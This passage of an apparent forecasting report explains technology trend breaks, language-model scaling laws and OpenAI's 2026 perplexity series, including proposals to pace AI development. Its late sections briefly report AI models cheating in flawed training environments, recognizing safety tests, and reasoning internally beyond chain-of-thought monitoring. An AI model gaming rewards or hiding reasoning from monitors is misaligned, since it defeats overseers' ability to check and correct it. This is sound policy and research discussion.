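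Researchers disagree about whether this is typical of nuclear power. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. It reports much milder increases in many places and a steady decline in South Korea, and concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Koomey and colleagues reply that South Korea is the only one of the seven where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures come from the national utility and were not independently audited.

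China is a newer counterexample. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) find that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. They credit domestic suppliers, stable regulation and state support. Rising costs therefore seem common but avoidable, so a forecaster needs to know how a country builds its reactors as well as how many it has built.

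### How often technologies jump ahead of trend

We can't infer from these four cases how often trends break. AI Impacts provides base rates for one kind of break, a sudden jump ahead of the trend, which it calls a discontinuity. It measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention has now taken it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

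AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from ship sizes to chess ratings. It found jumps to at least ten years ahead of trend in 20 of them, and to at least 100 years ahead in 15. Many of these depended on patchy data, so it also judged whether each earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point definitely departed from it. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump of at least 100 years that passed this test. Ten events produced these jumps. Nuclear weapons, for example, put the energy released per unit weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend.

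In the AI Impacts sample, only 1.4% of new data points were clear jumps of 100 or more years' progress. The true frequency is probably lower, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

Sudden jumps were more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building. Of 16 such trends, 13 jumped ahead by at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in structure heights. Of six trends closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could process in a day, only two jumped by ten years or more, and neither jumped by 100. One likely reason is that a builder who wants a record can pursue a single feature at the expense of everything else.

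Two of the areas involved AI. The ratings of the best chess programs never made a sudden jump equal to ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. Accuracy in image recognition didn't make such a jump either when AlexNet, a neural network, won a major competition in 2012, although only two earlier years of results were available for comparison.

A trend can also go far off course without a discontinuity. By September 2010, the cost of sequencing a genome was about 13 years ahead of the Moore's Law line, but it took nearly three years to get that far ahead. AI Impacts compares each data point with the one before, so it might not count any single step in that period as a jump. Its count of discontinuities also leaves out trends that slowed or stopped, such as airspeed after 1976.

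### Which breaks people could have foreseen

A physical limit can be visible long before a trend reaches it. Dennard described electrical leakage three decades before it stopped processor clock speeds from rising. Alexander suggests that a smart engineer could also have worked out the top speed of the last generation of aircraft engines in advance.

Whether anyone would pay for the next generation of faster planes was an economic question, and it was harder to predict when the money would stop. Missiles had already weakened one reason for building faster planes by 1957, but airspeed records kept rising for another 19 years. A forecaster who identified the right cause could still have been wrong about the timing by nearly two decades.

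Nobody could have told from genome prices before 2008 that a new sequencing method was about to replace the old one. People who followed the machines had some warning, because a sequencing center can only switch to machines that already exist. They would have found it harder to predict how far costs would fall before progress slowed again.

Rising difficulty and stricter regulation were the easiest causes to see, because they acted gradually. Drug companies could watch their productivity decline for decades, though they couldn't tell from the trend when the decline would end. French planners also had early evidence. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, cites an estimate that the real cost per kilowatt rose by 50% between 1974 and 1984. The increase caused little alarm, because costs were rising even faster in Germany and the United States,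 and because EDF expected larger reactors to be cheaper, though they turned out to be more expensive.

Forecasters kept assuming that experience would make nuclear plants cheaper to build. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite an international guideline that projects a 6% cost reduction for each doubling of experience once builders have completed 8 gigawatts of a design. The four American designs that had passed that threshold had all become more expensive.

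## Pretraining loss and perplexity as compute grows

Language models' prediction errors fall as a power law in the resources that developers use for training, a pattern similar to Wright's law. Researchers test this by training hundreds of small models and checking whether a larger one fits the same trend. Such experiments are hardly possible with reactors or airplanes.

### Loss and perplexity

In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The pretraining loss is the average over all positions, measured in nats. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers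 that determine its predictions, to reduce this loss.

Suppose a text begins "The cat sat" and continues "on the mat". If the model gives those three tokens probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, the penalties are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08 nats. The loss is their average, 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8.

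No model can reach a loss of zero on ordinary text, because some of it can't be reliably predicted, such as the next digit of a stranger's phone number. The loss a perfect predictor would still have is called the irreducible loss, and any loss above that is the reducible loss.

### Four fields, four slopes

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) examines how errors fall as training data grows in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. The researchers, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, cut each training set into pieces, each about twice as large as the last, and looked for the model size that worked best on each piece. The experiments used about 50 years of processing time on graphics chips.

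Errors followed a power law in all four fields, but the exponents differed widely. In image classification, the exponent was 0.309, so halving the error rate would take about nine times as much data. For models that predict the next word, it was only 0.066, so halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much text.

Better network designs lowered the line without making it steeper. Two different kinds of network had almost the same exponent at predicting words. Hestness and colleagues expected the line to be flat at both ends, because a model with very little data can only guess and one with enough data reaches the irreducible error. None of their real applications reached the irreducible error. Some results on the largest datasets drifted above the line, but retuning the training settings usually closed much of the gap, so a bend can also come from poor tuning.

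### The formulas of 2020

Researchers at OpenAI then studied the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted a separate power law for each resource, assuming that the others were plentiful:

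L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 for the number of parameters N,

L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 for the number of training tokens D,

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 for compute C, in days of work at 10^15 operations a second.

Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. The network's shape hardly matters. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

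These formulas have no constant term, so if they held forever the loss would approach zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that it couldn't, and they found that their formulas contradict each other well before that. They recommended increasing data slowly as compute grows, so at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, the compute formula gives a lower loss than the data formula allows. They concluded that the trends had to break at or before this scale, where the loss would be about 1.7 nats, though they thought their estimate of the scale could be off by a factor of ten either way. They speculated that 1.7 nats might be roughly the irreducible loss of English text.

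### Chinchilla's formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Training a model takes approximately 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text.

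In one experiment, researchers set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. The smallest models had too little capacity and the largest trained on too little text, so the loss was lowest at a size in between. That best size grew in proportion to C^0.49, where C is compute, so developers should increase parameters and data by about the same proportion as compute grows.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to all their results:

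L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The constant is the estimated irreducible loss. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training data. Chinchilla, a model built to test the paper's conclusions, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so L is about 1.94 and perplexity is about 6.9.

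The table extends the formula to larger compute budgets. When each tenfold increase in compute is split evenly between parameters and tokens, both grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Reducible loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 0.247 | 6.9 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 0.175 | 6.5 |
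| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 0.124 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 0.088 | 5.9 |

The reducible loss falls by about 29% in every row, which makes a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The total loss falls by 3.7%, then 2.7%, then 2.0%, so its line flattens towards 1.69, which corresponds to a minimum perplexity of e^1.69, or about 5.4. Someone who plotted only the total loss might conclude that scaling was failing, even though the reducible loss was still on trend.

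Leaving out the constant also changes the slope. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.05, while Chinchilla's reducible loss falls at about 0.15. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used Chinchilla's formula to simulate models as small as Kaplan's. They counted parameters as Kaplan did, fitted a line without a constant, and got an exponent of just under 0.07. Much of the apparent disagreement about the pace of progress therefore came from differences in what the two studies plotted.

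Developers use such fits to forecast the loss of a large training run before paying for it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

### A second fit to the same experiments

The constant is hard to pin down, because it describes a point far beyond the data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the published formula. They didn't have the original results, so they read 240 of them off the positions and colors of the dots in one of the paper's charts. Their best fit was

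L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

One of Chinchilla's lead researchers confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the third term by about 15% at 1.4 trillion tokens. Its margin of error was suspiciously small and would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original formula also implied an ideal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the ratio of about 20 used in Hoffmann and colleagues' other methods and in Chinchilla itself. The new fit also gives about 20.

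The two formulas give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, 1.94 and 1.97 nats, but their forecasts differ more at larger compute. The lowest possible perplexity is 6.2 in the new fit instead of 5.4, and the loss of 1.81 that the table shows for 100 times Chinchilla's compute is slightly below the new fit's floor. Besiroglu and colleagues give their floor a standard error of 0.03, which assumes that the formula has the right shape.

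### How a good fit gave bad advice

Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much data when compute grows tenfold. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), the Kaplan scaling law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but developers trained all three on 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer.

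Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about 30% of the compute. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, the best-proportioned training run would have needed about half of Gopher's compute. The oversized models were also more expensive to use, because running costs rise with model size.

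One cause was that Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers, out of their parameter counts because the remaining parameters gave cleaner trends. This hardly matters in a large model, but one of their small models had about 390,000 parameters outside the table and 6.4 million in it. From that model to one with 48 layers, the full parameter count grows about 230-fold, while Kaplan's count grows about 3,750-fold. If the data also grew 230-fold, model size would be proportional to C^0.5 on the full count and to C^0.6 on Kaplan's, where C is compute.

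Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to simulate Kaplan's full range of model sizes and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding parameters.

Porian and colleagues used more compute, with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the method step by step. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues found before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text per training step). The table gives their results on one of two datasets.

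| Method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's original set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to the length of training | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and other settings, without decay | 0.50 |

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers raise it gradually during a warmup and then often lower it again. Kaplan's warmup lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the entire ideal training run for some small models. Those models therefore needed extra text to complete the warmup, which made larger models seem to need relatively little. Correcting how the learning rate was lowered, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, made little difference.

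The quality of the fit didn't reveal that the exponent was wrong. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, the line with the wrong exponent explained 99.9% of the variation in the best model size, and the corrected line explained 99.7%. The same errors affected all the small models, so their results fell close to a straight line with the wrong slope.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Many developers train small models for longer because those are cheaper to run. In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, a model a quarter of Chinchilla's size, trained on four times as much text, would have a slightly higher loss (1.99 instead of 1.97) but would need only about a quarter of the computation for each token it writes.

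### Why loss might follow a power law

Researchers have several explanations for the straight line, and these imply different things about how it could end.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model learns separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. Suppose the nth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to n^−(1+α). Once the model has learned the first n skills, the remaining ones have a combined frequency proportional to n^−α. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its size N, and each skill reduces the loss by a similar amount when it is needed, reducible loss falls as N^−α.

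The same reasoning gives an exponent for data. A model has to encounter a skill a certain number of times to learn it, so with D tokens it can learn about D^(1/(1+α)) skills, and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 for model size then implies about 0.25 for data. The published fit was close, at 0.28, but the refit gave 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. If the theory is right, the line will continue until there are no rarer skills left to learn or skill frequencies stop following a power law.

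*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical properties of text to derive how fast loss falls with more training data. Earlier words help to predict the next one, but the correlation between two words weakens with the distance n between them, as n^−β. A model can only learn a correlation that stands out from the random noise in its training data, and with P tokens that noise is proportional to P^(−1/2). The model can therefore use words up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). The loss from ignoring all words more than n back falls as n^−γ. Substituting the model's maximum distance for n shows that the reducible loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

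Both β and γ are properties of the text, so Cagnetta and colleagues could predict the slope without fitting it to the losses. The prediction closely matched the results from small models they trained on short stories and on Wikipedia. In this theory, the loss levels off early if the model can't read far enough back. Otherwise it approaches the unpredictability that remains no matter how much earlier text a model uses.

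Another group of theories also traces the line to regularities in text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts with the power law in word frequencies, uses it to get the rate at which new words appear as a body of text grows, and derives the line from that rate. The derivation does not explain why the unpredictability of language follows a power law.

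Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the data hardly affects the exponents. They trace them to the mathematics of the Transformer:

- Learning slows down as the model's predictions become more confident, so part of the loss falls with the cube root of training time.
- A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and the resulting interference is inversely proportional to the network's width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found this pattern in toy models.
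- Layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, so another part of the loss is inversely proportional to depth.

The number of parameters, N, is proportional to width squared times depth. If width and depth grow together, each is proportional to N^(1/3), so the loss due to limited size falls as N^(−1/3). If compute, C, is split evenly between size and data, reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), or 32% for each tenfold increase in compute. Chinchilla's published formula gives 29% and the refit 34%.

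Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence is stronger for training time than for width and depth. They note that Cagnetta and colleagues' theory gives data exponents of only 0.14 to 0.19, which match early training but not the steeper decline later. Each theory could be right about a different stage. If Liu and Gore are right about the later stage, running out of new text would not by itself end the trend, because developers could keep training on text they had already used. A better training method would shift the line down without making it steeper, as Hestness and colleagues observed in 2017.

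### Scarce text and changing exponents

Chinchilla's formula assumes that the model trains on each token only once. But good text is now scarce enough that developers often repeat it, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out.

In the formula, model size and data contribute separately, so going from 1.4 trillion to 4.4 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.045 nats whether the model has 70 million parameters or 70 billion. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested this on sets of unique text no larger than 400 million tokens. Extra text helped large models more than small ones, presumably because a small model can't absorb much more. The paper proposes a formula in which the scarcer resource limits the benefit of adding more of the other. This suggests that new text matters more than Liu and Gore expect, but 400 million tokens is a tiny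 dataset, and Liu and Gore make an exception for datasets that are too small or too uniform.

Loss formulas may predict better if they link model size and data, even when text is plentiful. Kaplan's combined formula included this link, which Chinchilla's dropped. *Skaling* (2026) restores it while keeping Chinchilla-style exponents. On one large collection of training runs, its errors were about a third of Chinchilla's when extrapolating to larger models, and less than half when extrapolating to more data. Its advantage almost disappeared in the furthest extrapolations in both size and data.

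The exponents also depend on the training data. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fitted Chinchilla's formula to a model of biological cells and got exponents of 0.81 for size and 0.57 for data, with a floor of 2.90 nats. These exponents are far from Liu and Gore's one-third. However, their theory applies to data in which the next token is usually quite predictable, and the high floor suggests that cell data may not be that predictable. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) studies how the mix of training data changes the exponents of particle-physics models.

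Choosing training examples carefully might even improve performance faster than a power law. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Sorscher and colleagues that achieved this in both theory and practice. With higher-quality text, the best way to divide compute also seems to shift towards larger models and fewer tokens. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns against treating scaling laws like laws of physics, because data preparation can change the exponent and the power law itself may partly reflect the formulas researchers choose to fit.

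### Which perplexities can be compared

Experiments like Chinchilla's use the same kind of text and the same tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) for every model. Perplexities published for different models are often measured on different kinds of text or with different tokenizers, and the tokenizer alone can change the result a great deal.

Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage of 1,000 characters, with a total penalty of 500 nats. One splits the passage into 250 tokens, so its loss is 2.0 and its perplexity is 7.4. The other uses longer tokens and needs only 200, so its loss is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.2, although it predicted the passage equally well. Researchers can avoid this discrepancy by dividing the total penalty by the text's length in bytes, the units in which computers store characters. Both models then score 0.72 bits per byte (one bit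 is 0.693 nats). Hoffmann and colleagues used this measure for some of their comparisons.

Loss also depends on the test text. Kaplan and colleagues found that their models' loss was higher, by a roughly constant amount, on text from other sources than on the kind they had trained on. Some text is easier to predict, and a model predicts better when it can see more of the preceding text. Chinchilla's constant of 1.69 is almost the same as the 1.7 that Kaplan and colleagues guessed, but the two studies used different text and tokens, so the match may be a coincidence.

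Contamination, the presence of test text in the training data, is harder to correct for. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla had a perplexity of 7.16 and Gopher 7.75. Chinchilla was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over, and its whole training run was more than four times as long as Gopher's. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that leaked test text might have exaggerated the improvement, and gave more weight to tests such as MMLU, where leakage concerned them less.

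## Perplexity by calendar date: compute growth, efficiency gains and OpenAI's published series

A scaling law doesn't include dates, so forecasting the loss of next year's models also requires knowing how much compute developers will use by then and how efficiently they will use it. In November 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of its own models since 2022, a series that reflects all of these factors, and proposed that AI companies use the measure to agree on limits to development.

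### From compute to dates

The substitution that turns Wright's law into Moore's Law also turns a scaling law into a trend over time. Suppose that reducible loss R falls as C^(−b), where C is effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If training compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor h, then after t years

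R = R₀·(g·h)^(−bt).

Taking logarithms gives ln R = ln R₀ − b·(ln g + ln h)·t, a straight line. Its slope depends on b, g and h, and a chart of loss against dates can't separate them.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Reducible loss then falls by about a third each year under Chinchilla's published formula, and by 38% under Besiroglu and colleagues' refit. The table starts from Chinchilla and uses the published formula.

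| Year | Effective compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.247 | 1.94 | – |
| 1 | 15 | 0.164 | 1.85 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 225 | 0.110 | 1.80 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 3,375 | 0.073 | 1.76 | 0.036 |

The total loss should therefore flatten out over time even if effective compute grows at a constant rate. If it falls faster instead, either effective compute is growing faster than before or something about the measurement has changed.

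### Thirteen models and one codebase

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes perplexity as the main way the company has tracked its base models (those that have finished pretraining but had no further training) over the years. The published series covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model's perplexity on the same snapshot of its own code, which it kept out of the training data.

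OpenAI reports log-perplexity, another name for loss. Its post gives only a few values in the text, and others come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's response. The last column assumes natural logarithms, the usual convention.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
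| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 |

These perplexities are far below Chinchilla's 6.9, mostly because code is more predictable than ordinary text. Opening brackets need closing ones, and the same variable names recur. The series doesn't go back to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data prepared them poorly for code, so their scores would have understated their general ability.

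### The trend steepened in 2026

In their analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight segments to the series. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first segment and 14% a year in the second.

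The first segment isn't very straight. Log-perplexity fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out only months apart. The fitted line takes more than three years to fall that far. In the two years from GPT-4 to o3, log-perplexity fell by only 0.008. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models.

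At the end of 2025, extending either the line or the plateau would have given a poor forecast for 2026. Subtracting a year's decline of 0.022 from about 0.91 gives 0.89 for the end of 2026, but OpenAI had a model at 0.76 by that November. The difference is about six years of progress at the earlier rate.

The new slope is based on only about nine months of data. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. Log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the new slope and in nearly three years at the old one.

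OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is partly an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

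A change of tokenizer could have distorted the earlier part of the series. OpenAI moved to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91, so GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a larger improvement than the chart shows. The plateau would then be less flat, but the tokenizer change can't explain the steep fall that began almost two years later.

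The mix of training data could matter too. If OpenAI has been adding more code, its models would get better at predicting code without improving as much on other text. A second series on ordinary prose would help test this.

### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers use the perplexity series and other measurements to agree on a limit, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring method, which is to read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Further limits would follow. In September he had already called for widely mandated safety standards with outside enforcement, and for regulators to make AI companies publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist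 says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

Pachocki is worried about research on pretraining itself. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when the model at 0.76 suddenly began producing groundbreaking results. He thinks something similar could happen in deep learning as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up.

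A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on training compute because it accounts for gains in efficiency. If developers learn to get the same loss from a tenth of the compute, a compute limit allows much stronger models than its designers intended. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

Choosing the perplexity limit is hard, however. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki proposed no first limit and no date. He says it wasn't clear in advance which capabilities would appear at which perplexity, so a limit at 0.70 would guard against abilities that nobody can yet identify.

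How much a given improvement means depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which nobody knows either. If it is 0.70, a fall from 0.76 to 0.73 halves the reducible loss. If it is 0.30, the same fall cuts the reducible loss by only 7%. OpenAI expects that as models approach the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. A series of limits at equal intervals would then allow ever larger jumps in ability.

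Companies also need a common test, which is possible at least when OpenAI cooperates. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's dataset with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called this a special case and said that other comparisons might need bits per byte and different test data. OpenAI can't share its code with every rival, and a public test set would soon leak into training data.

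The most serious objection is that loss doesn't reflect changes made to a model after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same.

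OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scores only 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

According to IT之家, Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Flawed training environments can teach a model to cheat to raise its score, so the limit might increase the risk it was meant to reduce. He adds that recent Claude models with more pretraining behaved better in automated tests for misalignment. Their scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. But the models have also become better at recognizing tests, which makes these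 results harder to interpret.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors inside the companies. He would also have developers wait for a period before using a new model to build its successor. The two proposals are more similar than the headlines suggest, because Pachocki also wants measurements besides perplexity and lists among its weaknesses that it doesn't show the effects of reinforcement learning. They differ mainly in how much weight to give the base model. Kaplan concedes that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down, which is the danger Pachocki has in mind.

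### How fast training compute has grown

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), the first large study of training compute, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown by a factor of 11.5 a year. The total increase was about 300,000-fold.

Hardware gets cheaper far more slowly. If the compute one dollar buys increases 1.4-fold a year, spending has to rise 8.2-fold a year to sustain the trend. At that rate, a training run that cost $10 million in 2018 would have been followed by one costing about $26 trillion in 2025, close to the yearly output of the United States. In a more careful projection, Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the cost would exceed US economic output by 2026.

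Growth slowed long before that. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means a doubling every 5.2 months. This is still faster than the growth in chip supply. The AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both rates continued, the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips would double every year. Starting from 5%, it would reach 100% in a little over four years.

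GPT-5, released in 2025, was an early sign that this growth in compute was hard to sustain. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and at that rate GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for a 10^27-operation run. OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for serving customers.

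OpenAI had also found cheaper ways to improve its models, and GPT-4.5 had disappointed. In You's view, a hundredfold increase in compute every two years is unrealistic because it requires tenfold growth each year. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, since it requires nearly fivefold growth each year. Epoch AI's researchers expected the next generation to return to larger pretraining runs.

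IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far less. GPT-4 used roughly 2 × 10^25 in 2022. Four years of growth at Epoch AI's trend of fivefold a year would have taken that to more than 10^28, over 100 times as much as those Claude models used. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the trend describes leading models and most Claude models are not Anthropic's largest. Still, it shows that recent progress can't all come from larger training runs.

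Compute estimates also allow a rough check on OpenAI's series. GPT-4.5 may have used about 3 × 10^26 operations, or 15 times as many as GPT-4. Under Chinchilla's formula, that alone should have cut reducible loss by a third. Loss actually fell by 0.034. If that was a third of GPT-4's reducible loss, the reducible loss was about 0.10 and the floor was about 0.81. OpenAI's later models went well below 0.81, so at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Loss on OpenAI's code may fall more slowly with compute than Chinchilla's loss on its own text, the change of tokenizer may have raised the later score, or the compute estimates may be off. Chinchilla's formula therefore helps explain how a dated trend works, but it can't convert OpenAI's perplexities into effective compute.

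### Measuring gains in efficiency

Outsiders can estimate training compute, the number of operations in a training run, from the chips used and the run's length. Efficiency gains are harder to estimate because they depend on how much compute an old method would have needed to match a new one.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected published results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which efficiency improves over time. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year, close to the threefold gain in the illustration above, but the 95% range runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

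Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace efficiency gains to particular inventions. Earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models and measured the loss of efficiency, which accounted for less than a factor of 10. They estimated that other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10, for a total below 100.

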